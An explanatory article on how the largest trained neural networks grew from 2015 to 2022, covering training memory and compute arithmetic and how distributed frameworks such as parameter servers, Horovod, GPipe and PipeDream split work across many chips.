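# Growth in the size of the largest trained neural networks, 2015 to 2022, and the role of distributed training frameworks

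## What model size measures and why a large model does not fit on one chip

A neural network computes its output using adjustable numbers called parameters, which are set during training. A model's size is the number of parameters it has. The largest dense networks, which use every parameter on every input, had under a billion parameters in 2015 and 540 billion in 2022. Sparse networks, which use only a small fraction of their parameters on each input, passed a trillion in the same period. Chip memory grew far less. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) gives 32 GB for NVIDIA's V100 and 40 or 80 GB for its successor, the A100, enough to train a model with one or two billion parameters by ordinary means. Nearly all larger models depended on distributed training frameworks, software that spreads a single model over many chips.

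### Parameters, gradients and optimizers

Almost every language model to set a size record since 2018 has been a transformer, a network built from a stack of layers with the same structure. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width. Each layer multiplies these lists by large matrices, and the entries of the matrices are the model's parameters.

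*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a standard transformer with L layers and width h has about 12Lh² parameters. Of the 12h² in each layer, 4h² are in the attention block, which mixes information between tokens, and 8h² are in the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so the formula gives about 174 billion parameters. The table that turns tokens into lists of numbers accounts for the rest of OpenAI's reported total of 174.6 billion, usually rounded to 175 billion. A single layer of GPT-3 has 1.8 billion parameters, more than all of its predecessor, GPT-2 (1.5 billion).

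Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the network predicts the next token at every position in a batch of text, and the program measures the error. The backward pass computes the gradient, which has one number for each parameter showing how much the error would change if that parameter changed slightly. An optimizer then uses the gradient to update the parameters. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square, and uses them to compute each update.

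This arithmetic runs on chips called accelerators, which are graphics processors (GPUs), mostly from NVIDIA, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A server with several accelerators, usually 8 or 16, is called a node. Links within a node are faster than links between nodes.

### Three kinds of record

"The largest model" can refer to three different achievements, and the model sizes involved can differ by a factor of ten or more. The most demanding is fully training a dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, describes a dense model with 175 billion parameters that was trained on 300 billion tokens and then tested.

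A sparse model reaches a high parameter count with less computation. The common design is the mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) lists Google's Switch Transformer at 1,500 billion parameters, with 0.10 percent active for each token, and Google's GShard at 619 billion, with 0.25 percent active. Both therefore use about 1.5 billion parameters per token, roughly the size of GPT-2. Switch has more than eight times as many total parameters as GPT-3, but by the same paper's figures its training took about a quarter of the arithmetic, and GShard's took about a twenty-fourth.

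Total parameters determine how much memory a model needs, and active parameters determine how much arithmetic each token requires. Comparing a sparse model's total with a dense model's is therefore misleading. *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, by the research group Epoch AI, cautions that size is hardly comparable across architectures and gives mixture-of-experts models as its example. *UberWeb* (2026) lists a recent open model, Trinity Large, with 400 billion total and 13 billion active parameters. It has more than twice as many total parameters as GPT-3 but less than a tenth as many active ones. Its training still took about four times as much arithmetic as GPT-3's, because it used 17 trillion tokens.

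Capacity demonstrations are short runs showing that a model of a given size fits and executes. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, ran training steps on a dense model of one trillion parameters with 3,072 A100s. They measured the speed and estimated that full training on 450 billion tokens would take 84 days, but they did not finish training the model. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, ran models of up to 170 billion parameters on 400 V100s, while Turing-NLG, the record model that Microsoft actually trained with their software, had 17 billion. They also calculated that a trillion parameters would fit on 1,024 GPUs, but said that training such a model on that hardware would probably take more than a year.

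A capacity demonstration shows whether the memory and software are sufficient, but not whether anyone can afford the full training run or whether the finished model would perform well. This also matters for trend lines, because Epoch AI's early dataset, as it acknowledges, leaned towards models whose developers wanted to test how large a model can be.

Growth in any of these counts needs a unit, and forecasters often use orders of magnitude (OOM, factors of ten) per year. A rate of g OOM per year multiplies size by 10^g each year. A doubling is log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.301 of an order of magnitude, so

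doubling time ≈ 0.301/g years ≈ 3.6/g months.

A quantity growing at 0.3 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year doubles about once a year, and one growing at 1 OOM per year doubles every 3.6 months. Rounding the growth rate distorts the doubling time more when growth is slow. Villalobos and colleagues list a doubling time of 39.1 months for 0.1 OOM per year, while converting 0.1 directly gives 36, because they rounded the slope to one digit. A rate rounded to 0.1 could correspond to a doubling time anywhere from 24 to 72 months. At 0.9 OOM per year the discrepancy is small, with 4.2 months in their table and 4.0 by direct conversion.

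### Sixteen bytes per parameter

In a 16-bit format each parameter takes two bytes, so GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters occupy 3 GB. Yet Rajbhandari and colleagues point out that standard software could not train GPT-2 on one GPU with 32 GB of memory. Most of the memory used in training holds what they call model states, which are the parameters, the gradients and the optimizer's data.

The count depends on the number format. Large runs use mixed precision: they do most of the arithmetic in 16-bit numbers, which accelerators process much faster, and keep a second copy of the parameters in 32 bits for the updates. The copy is necessary because a typical update is tiny compared with the parameter it changes, and a 16-bit number would often round it away. Adam's two running averages are also in 32 bits. For each parameter the memory then holds:

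| Item | Bytes per parameter | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | GPT-3 (175 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter, 16-bit | 2 | 3 GB | 350 GB |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 3 GB | 350 GB |
| Parameter, 32-bit copy | 4 | 6 GB | 700 GB |
| Average of the gradient | 4 | 6 GB | 700 GB |
| Average of its square | 4 | 6 GB | 700 GB |
| Total | 16 | 24 GB | 2,800 GB |

The last three items before the total are the optimizer's share, 12 bytes, so the rule is often written as 2 + 2 + 12 = 16. Training GPT-2 therefore takes 24 GB, rather than the 3 GB needed for its 16-bit parameters alone. GPT-3 needs 2.8 TB, so its model states alone fill at least 88 V100s with 32 GB each, or eleven nodes of eight. Running a trained model takes far less memory, since only the 16-bit parameters have to be in memory. Villalobos and colleagues note that OPT-175B, an openly released model of GPT-3's size, runs on 16 V100s.

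The total of 16 bytes per parameter depends on the training recipe. *Infra Math for LLM Training* (2025) calculates that training entirely in 32 bits also takes 16 bytes (4 for the parameter, 4 for the gradient, 8 for Adam), so mixed precision saves no memory on model states, though it speeds up training and makes intermediate results smaller. The same guide describes 16-bit arithmetic with 32-bit gradients as today's standard, which raises the total to 18 if the optimizer's 12 bytes stay the same. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek kept 32-bit gradients in its V3 model for stability, according to the case study *Memory*. An optimizer that stores less can bring the total below 16. Kaplan and colleagues trained their models above a billion parameters with Adafactor, which stores coarser statistics than Adam, and cited memory as the reason.

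### Activations

Model states explain most of the gap, but GPT-2's 24 GB would still leave 8 GB free on a 32 GB chip. Most of the remaining memory goes to activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the program must keep until the backward pass has used them. Activations grow with the amount of text being processed at once, while model states stay the same size. Rajbhandari and colleagues put GPT-2's activations at about 60 GB for 32 sequences of about a thousand tokens each.

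Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, derive a formula for one transformer layer in 16-bit training:

activation memory per layer ≈ sbh (34 + 5as/h) bytes

Here s is the number of tokens in a sequence, b the number of sequences, h the width and a the number of attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention calculation. The 34 is the number of bytes the layer stores per token per unit of width, with 11 in the attention block, 19 in the feed-forward block and 4 in the steps that normalize the values between them. The second term comes from comparing tokens with one another. Each head produces an s-by-s table that takes 5 bytes per entry, so this term grows with the square of the sequence length.

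GPT-3 has 96 heads and sequences of 2,048 tokens, which makes the second term 80, more than twice the first. For a single sequence, each layer then stores 2.9 GB and all 96 layers store about 275 GB, nearly the memory of nine V100s. Each training step of GPT-3 covered roughly 1,560 sequences, and holding them all at once would take over 400 TB. Frameworks avoid this by processing a few sequences at a time and adding up the gradients before each update.

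Training programs also discard most activations. With full recomputation, the program keeps only the input of each layer, which takes 2sbh bytes, and repeats the layer's forward calculation when the backward pass reaches it. For one GPT-3 sequence, this cuts activation memory from 275 GB to about 5 GB, but Korthikanti and colleagues found that it adds 30 to 40 percent to the training time. In 2022 they improved on this by recomputing only the attention tables, which take up much memory but need little arithmetic. For GPT-3, that saves 70 percent of the activation memory and adds 2.7 percent to the arithmetic.

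Recomputation reduces GPT-2's 60 GB of activations to about 8 GB. Together with 24 GB of model states, that fills a 32 GB chip, leaving no room for communication buffers or for memory lost in gaps too small to use. A smaller batch helps a little. With one sequence per GPU, Rajbhandari and colleagues trained models of up to 1.38 billion parameters on 32 GB chips using ordinary data parallelism, compared with the 2 billion suggested by dividing 32 GB by 16 bytes per parameter.

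### The arithmetic takes centuries on one chip

More memory would not have made GPT-3 trainable on a single chip. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 floating-point operations (FLOP). The backward pass costs about twice as much, because it needs gradients both for the parameters and for the inputs of each layer; *CWM* (2025) sets out this derivation. The sum is 6 operations per parameter per token:

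C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute, N the number of parameters active on each token and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues introduced the estimate for language models in 2020. Researchers still use it with active parameters as N, as *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) does. The estimate leaves out the compute used to compare tokens in the attention block, which depends on the length of the text and not on the parameter count. For GPT-3, this omission amounts to between one and two percent. With GPT-3's 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, C is 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

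Narayanan and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3 on one V100 would take about 288 years. At the V100's peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second, it would take 80 years, but no training run sustains the peak. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilization, and 288 years corresponds to about 28 percent if one counts only the 6ND operations. According to Patterson and colleagues, OpenAI's actual run used 10,000 V100s for 14.8 days, or 405 chip-years, at a measured speed of about 20 percent of the peak.

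Recomputation repeats the forward pass, which raises the number of operations per parameter per token from about 6 to about 8. Narayanan and colleagues use the figure of 8 to estimate that training GPT-3 on 1,024 of the faster A100s would take 34 days.

Memory and time are therefore separate reasons to use many chips, and they require very different numbers of chips. Eighty-eight V100s could hold GPT-3's model states, but at the speed OpenAI measured, they would have needed more than four and a half years to train it. OpenAI used over a hundred times as many. Even a single GPU can get around the memory limit by swapping parameters in and out of the server's main memory, but the arithmetic would still take centuries. Sparse models need more memory relative to arithmetic. At 16 bytes per parameter, Switch Transformer's 1.5 trillion parameters would take 24 TB, more than eight times GPT-3's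 requirement, although each token takes about as much arithmetic as in GPT-2.

### Four ways to divide the work

Frameworks divide training in four ways, and the largest runs combine several of them. In data parallelism, every accelerator holds a full copy of the model and works on different training examples. After each step, an operation called all-reduce sums the gradients from all accelerators and gives each one the result, which keeps the copies identical. Data parallelism speeds up training but does not reduce the memory each chip needs.

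Pipeline parallelism places different layers on different accelerators, each of which passes its results to the next. The framework splits each batch into small pieces and feeds them in one after another to keep the later accelerators from sitting idle.

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within a layer across several accelerators, each of which computes part of the layer's result. The accelerators have to combine these parts in every layer, so the method works best within a node, where the links between them are fast.

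Sharded data parallelism, which Rajbhandari and colleagues introduced as ZeRO, gives each accelerator different examples and a share of the model states. In the complete form of ZeRO, each accelerator fetches the parameters it lacks from the others shortly before using them, then discards them.

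## 2015 to 2017: more chips, each holding a full copy of the model

Data parallelism came into wide use first because it leaves the model unchanged. In image recognition, training runs grew from one server with eight GPUs to 1,024 GPUs by the end of 2017. The largest dense models stayed at or below about a billion parameters. The software for these runs developed from systems built for CPU clusters.

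### DistBelief and the parameter server

Dean, Corrado and colleagues described Google's DistBelief in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (2012). GPUs of the time typically had less than 6 GB of memory, so DistBelief ran on the CPUs of thousands of machines instead. It split each copy of the model over several machines and ran many copies on different parts of the data.

Splitting a network across machines sped up some networks much more than others. A speech network with 42 million parameters ran 2.2 times as fast on eight machines as on one, but adding more machines slowed it down because its fully connected layers required them to exchange too much data. An image network with 1.7 billion parameters ran more than 12 times as fast on 81 machines. Each of its units took input from only a small patch of the layer below, so the machines needed to exchange relatively little data.

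The copies coordinated through a parameter server, a group of machines that each stored a share of the current parameters. Each worker (a machine or chip running one copy) fetched the parameters, computed a gradient on a small batch and sent it to the server, which applied it immediately. In DistBelief's main method the workers ran asynchronously, each at its own pace, so a slow or broken machine did not hold up the others. This mattered a great deal on shared clusters. *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with the Parameter Server* (Li, Andersen and colleagues, 2014) reports that, over three months at a large internet company, about a quarter of jobs using some 10,000 machine-hours failed.

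Li and colleagues turned the parameter server into a general open-source system in which the user chooses how far out of sync the workers may get. Their largest experiment used 800 workers and 200 servers to train a model with 65 billion features and one weight per feature, far more weights than any neural network of the time had. But the model was a logistic regression that predicted clicks on advertisements, and each example involved only a few features. With 100 workers, each needed just 7.8 percent of the weights, whereas every worker training a dense neural network needs all of them.

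### Stale gradients and the return to synchronous training

*TensorFlow* (Abadi, Barham and colleagues, 2016) describes Google's successor to DistBelief, also called TensorFlow. The system represented training as a graph of operations and distributed the graph over machines, which could contain GPUs. Parameter servers became ordinary parts of the graph that users could reprogram. TensorFlow could also split one model across devices, but in early versions the user had to decide where each operation went (Hasheminezhad, Shirzad and colleagues, 2021, *Towards a Scalable and Distributed Infrastructure for Deep Learning Applications*).

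Abadi and colleagues designed TensorFlow for asynchronous training, then began testing synchronous methods. The problem with asynchronous training is that gradients become stale, because other workers change the parameters while one worker computes its gradient. In *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2017) measured staleness as the number of updates between when a worker reads the parameters and when its gradient is used. With 40 workers training an 18-layer version of Google's image network Inception, the average was 14.5 updates in the top layer and 39 in the bottom one. The bottom layer has the stalest gradients because the forward pass reads it first and the backward pass reaches it last.

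Chen and colleagues tested how staleness affects accuracy by using old gradients to train a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Its error rose from 0.36 percent to 0.47 percent at an average staleness of 20 updates, and to 0.79 percent at 50. Since staleness grows with the number of workers, adding chips could make the model less accurate.

In synchronous training, the server waits for all the gradients, averages them and makes one update. This gives the same result as training on one machine with a larger batch, but each step takes as long as the slowest worker. In a test with 100 workers, the 98th gradient arrived within two seconds in 80 percent of steps, but the last one did so in only 30 percent, and the longest wait was 310 seconds. Chen and colleagues therefore added a few backup workers and dropped the last gradients to arrive in each step. With 212 workers, Inception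 finished training 18 hours sooner this way than with asynchronous updates, and its accuracy was about half a percentage point higher. With 53 workers the asynchronous run was three hours faster, so the speed advantage of synchronous training depended on using many workers. TensorFlow's later built-in strategy for data parallelism across machines supports only synchronous updates.

Traffic at the parameter servers remained a problem. Abadi and colleagues trained Inception-v3 with up to 200 GPU workers and got diminishing returns, because the workers competed for the same 17 server tasks. They also timed an almost empty training step, in which workers only fetched and updated a 1 GB model (about 250 million 32-bit parameters). The step took 1.0 second with one worker and 7.2 seconds with 100.

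### Ring all-reduce

Suppose n chips each hold a gradient of b bytes. A single parameter server would have to receive nb bytes and send nb bytes at every step. Ring all-reduce replaces the server with a ring of chips, each of which splits its gradient into n chunks of b/n bytes.

1. In each of n − 1 rounds, every chip sends one chunk to its neighbour and adds the chunk it receives to its own. At the end, each chip holds one chunk summed over all chips.
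2. In another n − 1 rounds, the chips pass the finished chunks around the ring until each has the whole sum.

Every chip therefore sends 2(n − 1) chunks:

bytes sent per chip = 2(n − 1) × b/n = 2b(n − 1)/n

In a ring of 8 chips, each chip sends 1.75 times the size of the gradients per step. With 256 chips it sends 1.99 times, and the figure never exceeds 2. An image network with 25 million parameters has 100 MB of 32-bit gradients, so each chip sends less than 200 MB per step, however many chips take part. A single parameter server for 256 chips would have to receive 25.6 GB per step and send the same amount. However, the number of rounds grows with the number of chips, and each round has a fixed delay, so a long ring is slow for small gradients.

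According to *Horovod* (Sergeev and Del Balso, 2018), the method comes from a 2009 paper by Patarasuk and Yuan, and the Chinese company Baidu promoted it for deep learning in early 2017 with a modified version of TensorFlow. NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, provided a version optimized for GPUs, and its second release made that version work across several machines. At Uber, Sergeev and Del Balso built on Baidu's code, replaced its implementation of the method with NCCL's, and released the result as Horovod, a separate package that worked with existing installations of TensorFlow. Users had to add only four operations to a single-GPU program to distribute it. On 128 GPUs, standard TensorFlow had wasted about half the hardware's capacity, while Horovod reached 88 percent of ideal speed on two image networks.

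A third model, VGG-16, has many more parameters per layer than the other two. Faster network cards sped up its training by 30 percent, compared with 3 to 4 percent for the others. In data parallelism, larger models create more network traffic even when they fit in memory.

### ImageNet in one hour

Fast communication helps only if training still works with the large batches that many chips produce. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues at Facebook tested this in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017). They trained ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, on ImageNet, a standard set of 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Training took 29 hours on eight NVIDIA P100 GPUs with a batch of 256 images (32 per GPU), and one hour on 256 GPUs with a batch of 8,192.

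The main adjustment was to multiply the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, by k when the batch is k times larger. With learning rate η, k steps on small batches move the parameters by η times the sum of the k gradients. If the parameters barely change during those steps, each gradient is close to what it would have been at the start. One step on the combined batch uses the average of those gradients, which is the sum divided by k, so it needs a learning rate of kη to move the parameters equally far.

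The assumption fails early in training, when the network changes quickly. Goyal and colleagues therefore raised the learning rate gradually from 0.1 to 3.2 over the first five passes through the data. They ran each setting five times:

| Batch | Learning rate | Error on test images |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | 3.2, reached gradually | 23.74% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 from the start | 24.84% |
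| 8,192 | 0.1, not adjusted | 41.67% |

With both adjustments, accuracy was 76.3 percent, practically the same as on eight GPUs. For communication between servers, Goyal and colleagues used a form of all-reduce that sends the same number of bytes as a ring but in fewer rounds (10 instead of 62 for their 32 servers), and found it three times as fast. They also sent each layer's gradient while the GPUs were still computing the next one, so most of the communication added no training time.

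In *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD*, Akiba and Suzuki (2017) trained ResNet-50 to 74.9 percent accuracy in 15 minutes, using 1,024 P100s and a batch of about 32,000. By 2018, ImageNet batches had reached 64,000. Adding chips shortened training but did not reduce total GPU time. The eight-GPU run took 232 GPU-hours, and both of the faster runs took about 256.

### Why adding copies stops helping

Goyal and colleagues found that the error began to rise beyond a batch size of 8,192, reaching 24.79 percent at 16,384. Using a dataset five times as large did not noticeably change this limit. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei offered a general explanation in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018).

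The gradient from a batch is an estimate of the true gradient, the average over all possible data. Its variance falls in proportion to 1/B, where B is the batch size. With a small batch the estimate is mostly noise, and doubling the batch roughly halves the number of steps needed. With a very large batch the estimate is already almost exact, and doubling it again gains next to nothing. The changeover lies near the noise scale, which in simplified form is

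B_noise ≈ tr(Σ)/|G|²

Here |G|² is the squared length of the true gradient, and tr(Σ) is the variance of the gradient across examples, summed over all parameters. At batch size B, the best possible progress in one step is the maximum for any batch size divided by (1 + B_noise/B), so a batch equal to the noise scale gets half that maximum.

For a full training run, McCandlish and colleagues derive a trade-off between the number of steps S and the number of examples processed E:

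(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the number of steps needed with an enormous batch, and E_min the number of examples needed with a tiny one. Their ratio E_min/S_min is the critical batch size, which the theory predicts to be close to the noise scale. Because E = B × S, the formula gives both costs for any batch:

| Batch, relative to critical size | Steps, relative to minimum | Examples, relative to minimum |
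|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

If each chip handles a fixed number of examples per step, training time is proportional to the number of steps, and total arithmetic is proportional to the number of examples processed. Increasing the batch from a tenth of the critical batch size to the critical size takes ten times as many chips and cuts training time by a factor of 5.5. Another tenfold increase in chips cuts the time by a factor of only 1.8 and multiplies the total arithmetic by 5.5.

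The derivation assumes a well-tuned learning rate and a simple local shape of the error, and McCandlish and colleagues claim accuracy only to an order of magnitude. Its predictions were that accurate on tasks with critical sizes from 20 examples, for a small image model, to thousands or more. For the full five-against-five version of the video game Dota 2, they could measure only the noise scale, which was at least 10 million. They measured a critical size of about 15,000 for ImageNet, though others had trained efficiently with batches of 64,000 using newer optimization techniques. At 32 images per GPU, batches of 15,000 and 64,000 images would be spread over roughly 500 and 2,000 GPUs.

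The limit depends on the task and on how far training has progressed. As the error falls, the true gradient shrinks relative to the noise, and larger batches become useful. In tests on language models of several sizes, the noise scale at a given error hardly depended on the number of parameters. Larger models reached lower errors, so they could eventually use larger batches.

### Many chips, small models

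The runs with the most chips did not train the largest models:

| Model | Parameters | Hardware | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Goyal and colleagues | 25 million | 256 GPUs | 1 hour |
| ResNet-50, Akiba and Suzuki | 25 million | 1,024 GPUs | 15 minutes |
| Language model, *Word Sense Disambiguation with LSTM* (2017) | 1.05 billion | 1 GPU | 4.5 months, unfinished |

The language model in the table is an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time and was standard before the transformer. Its size comes mostly from its vocabulary of a million words. Two tables, each with 512 numbers per word, would account for about 97 percent of the parameters. One table is for reading words and the other for predicting them. Abadi and colleagues mention a similar model with 1.04 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 800,000 words. Each training step in such a model reads only the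 rows of the input table for the words it processes, so the parameter count overstates how much arithmetic the step does. The 137-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that Google researchers published in 2017 was designed to use only some of its parameters for each input.

Memory was a constraint for language models. *Language Modeling at Scale* (2018) describes an LSTM that would have needed more than 9.8 GB on each GPU with the full vocabulary of 800,000 words. Adding GPUs would not have helped, since each one would have needed the same amount. Cutting the vocabulary to about 100,000 words reduced the requirement to 1.3 GB.

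Image models stayed small even though GPUs had enough memory for much larger ones. ResNet-50's parameters, gradients and optimizer data take about 300 MB in 32-bit numbers, a small fraction of a GPU's memory even then. Language models could improve without more parameters. *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz et al., 2016) reported a model that cut the best single-model perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 51.3 to 30.0 with a twentieth of the previous best model's parameters. Epoch AI estimates that model sizes doubled only every 18 to 24 months until some point between 2016 and 2018, when growth in language models sped up.

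The data-parallel frameworks did little to help developers who wanted larger models. In 2018 Sergeev and Del Balso wrote that Horovod supported models that fit in one server, even if they spanned several of its GPUs, and listed adding examples of very large models as a next step.

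## 2018 and 2019: splitting one model over several chips

In 2018 and 2019, researchers at Google and NVIDIA released software that splits a single transformer over many chips, and the largest dense model grew from about one billion to 11 billion parameters. Google's GPipe puts different layers on each chip (pipeline parallelism). Google's Mesh-TensorFlow and NVIDIA's Megatron-LM split the matrices within each layer (tensor parallelism). GPT and BERT, two of the best-known language models of the time, could be trained without either method.

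### Which models needed splitting

The first GPT (June 2018) had 117 million parameters in 12 layers, and OpenAI trained it for a month on 8 GPUs. Google's BERT-large followed in October with 336 million parameters. *BERT* (2018) reports that its training took four days on 64 TPU chips. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model states of GPT take 1.9 GB and those of BERT-large 5.4 GB. Both models fit on one accelerator, so the extra chips only shortened training.

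GPT-2 (February 2019) is a borderline case. With Adam, its 1.5 billion parameters are slightly too many for ordinary data parallelism on a 32 GB GPU. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) reports that GPT-2 was trained for one week on 32 TPU v3 chips, which have 16 GB of memory per core. An optimizer that stores almost no data of its own would cut the model states from 24 GB to about 12 GB in 32-bit numbers, so a full copy could just fit on one core. It is therefore unclear from the hardware whether OpenAI split the model.

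| Model | Date | Parameters | Hardware and time | Split over several chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | June 2018 | 117 million | 8 GPUs, 1 month | No |
| BERT-large | October 2018 | 336 million | 64 TPU chips, 4 days | No |
| Mesh-TensorFlow language model | November 2018 | 4.9 billion | 512 TPU v2 cores, 13 hours | Yes, within layers |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 32 TPU v3 chips, 1 week | Borderline |
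| GPipe translation model | 2019 | 6 billion | 16 accelerators per copy | Yes, by layers |
| Megatron-LM | September 2019 | 8.3 billion | 512 V100s, about 9 days | Yes, within layers |
| T5 | October 2019 | 11 billion | Part of a 1,024-chip TPU v3 pod | Yes, within layers |

Google used Mesh-TensorFlow to train a dense language model three times the size of GPT-2 a few months before GPT-2 appeared.

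### GPipe

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *GPipe*, described a library for training any network that consists of a sequence of layers. Each training step works as follows:

1. GPipe divides the layers into K consecutive groups with similar computing costs and places each group on its own accelerator.
2. It cuts the batch into M equal micro-batches and feeds them to the first accelerator one after another. Each accelerator passes its results to the next and starts on the following micro-batch.
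3. The backward passes then run through the accelerators in the opposite order.
4. Each accelerator adds up its gradients over all M micro-batches and updates its parameters once.

Every micro-batch in a step uses the same parameters, so the update is the same for any number of partitions. Networks with batch normalization are an exception, because they would compute normalization statistics over each micro-batch instead of the full batch.

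GPipe also recomputes activations, storing only the inputs to each accelerator's group of layers. For a batch of N examples and a network of L layers, this changes the peak activation memory on an accelerator from the order of N × L to the order of

N + (L/K) × (N/M)

The first term is the memory for the stored inputs, and the second is the memory for the micro-batch that the accelerator is recomputing. With 48 layers, 32 examples, 8 accelerators and 32 micro-batches, the memory falls from 1,536 units to 38, where one unit is one layer's results for one example.

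Huang and colleagues measured the largest models that would fit. They used AmoebaNet, an image-recognition network, on accelerators with 8 GB and a transformer on TPU cores with 16 GB:

| Network | 1 accelerator, without GPipe | 1, with GPipe | 8 | 32 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmoebaNet | 82 million | 318 million | 1.8 billion | – | – |
| Transformer | 282 million | 786 million | 5.3 billion | 21.0 billion | 83.9 billion |

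Recomputation and smaller batches produced the gain on a single accelerator, and partitioning produced the rest. The transformer's maximum size grew in proportion to the number of accelerators because all its layers are the same size. AmoebaNet's layers vary in size, which makes them harder to divide evenly. The largest transformer had 1,663 layers and used about 13.5 GB of the 16 GB of memory on each core.

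Huang and colleagues built the 83.9-billion-parameter model to demonstrate capacity. The largest model they trained had 6 billion parameters in 128 layers, split over 16 accelerators. It translated 102 languages into English and outperformed separate 350-million-parameter models, each trained on one language pair. Their 557-million-parameter AmoebaNet, split over four accelerators, reached 84.4 percent accuracy on ImageNet.

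Besides needing a lot of memory, deep models could become unstable during training. After a few thousand steps, the large translation models became extremely confident in their predictions, and noise in the data then produced huge gradients that ruined the training. Huang and colleagues controlled the instability by giving deeper networks smaller initial parameters and by capping the values from which the model computes its predictions.

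### Idle time in a pipeline

In a pipeline, the last accelerator is idle until the first micro-batch reaches it, and the first accelerator is idle while it waits for gradients to come back. This idle time is called the pipeline bubble. Narayanan and colleagues derive its size for p stages and m micro-batches. Let t_f and t_b be the times one stage takes for the forward and backward passes of one micro-batch.

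The last stage waits for p − 1 forward passes at the start of the batch. After finishing its own work, it waits for p − 1 backward passes while the gradients travel to the first stage. The other stages wait at different moments but for the same total time:

idle time = (p − 1)(t_f + t_b)

Each stage does useful work for m(t_f + t_b), which is also how long the batch would take with no waiting. Dividing one by the other gives

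idle time / ideal time = (p − 1)/m

Huang and colleagues give the overhead as (K − 1)/(M + K − 1). With K = p and M = m, this is the same idle time divided by the total time, which includes the waiting. Four stages and eight micro-batches, for example, make a batch take 3/8 or 37.5 percent longer than the ideal, and each accelerator is idle for 3/11 or 27 percent of the total. For eight stages, the two measures are:

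| Micro-batches | Idle time relative to ideal time | Idle share of total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700% | 88% |
| 8 | 88% | 47% |
| 32 | 22% | 18% |
| 128 | 5% | 5% |

Huang and colleagues call the overhead negligible when there are at least four times as many micro-batches as stages, but at a ratio of four the formula gives an idle share of nearly 20 percent for a long pipeline. Their measurements fit the formula well. A transformer trained 6.3 times as fast with eight partitions and 32 micro-batches as with two partitions and one micro-batch, where only one accelerator works at a time. The formula predicts a factor of 6.6, and without idle time it would be 8.

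With only four micro-batches, the eight partitions reached 4.8, well above the predicted 2.9. One reason is that an accelerator can begin recomputing activations before the gradients arrive, which uses some of the waiting time. The comparison is also only approximate, because Huang and colleagues changed the batch size between settings where memory limits required it.

Using more micro-batches requires either a larger batch or smaller micro-batches, and very small ones use an accelerator inefficiently. Large batches worked well for the translation task, where German-to-English quality rose from 30.9 to 32.7 on the BLEU scale when the batch grew from 260,000 to 4 million tokens. GPipe must also keep the stored inputs of all m micro-batches until their backward passes. A later schedule reduces this to at most p micro-batches without changing the idle time, which interleaved schedules from 2021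 reduce.

Pipelines put little load on the network because each accelerator exchanges data only with its neighbours. Even on P100 GPUs without fast links, splitting the transformer into eight partitions instead of two made it 3.3 times as fast, against an ideal of 4.

### PipeDream and stale weights

*PipeDream* (Harlap, Narayanan and colleagues, 2018) had proposed a different pipeline five months before GPipe, to reduce the network traffic of data parallelism. The largest model tested, the image network VGG-16, took up only 550 MB.

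PipeDream starts new batches before earlier ones have finished. With four stages, it first admits four batches. Each stage then alternates between a forward pass for one batch and a backward pass for another, and updates its parameters after every backward pass. If the stages are well balanced, no GPU is idle after start-up.

The drawback is that parameters change while a batch is in the pipeline. In the four-stage example, the first stage runs the forward pass of batch 5 after the update from batch 1. By the time the gradients for batch 5 return, it has also applied the updates from batches 2, 3 and 4. The gradient is then computed from a mix of old and new parameters, so it is not the gradient for any single set of parameters. This lowered accuracy in experiments by Harlap and colleagues.

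Their remedy, weight stashing, keeps the parameters used in each forward pass until the matching backward pass. The gradients are then consistent within a stage but still stale. With n stages and w_i⁽ᵗ⁾ for the parameters of stage i after t updates, the update after step t uses the gradient at

w₁⁽ᵗ⁻ⁿ⁺¹⁾, w₂⁽ᵗ⁻ⁿ⁺²⁾, …, w_n⁽ᵗ⁾

The first stage therefore uses parameters that are n − 1 updates old, while the last stage uses current ones. An optional extension makes every stage use the same older version, but Harlap and colleagues found that it made a negligible difference and left it off.

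In tests, PipeDream reached the target accuracy up to five times as fast as synchronous data parallelism. The gain was largest for VGG-16, which has many parameters for the amount of computation it does, and only about 1.5-fold for Inception-v3. The GPUs were connected by networks running at 10 or 25 gigabits per second, far slower than the links in specialized clusters. Slow connections favour PipeDream because it sends less data.

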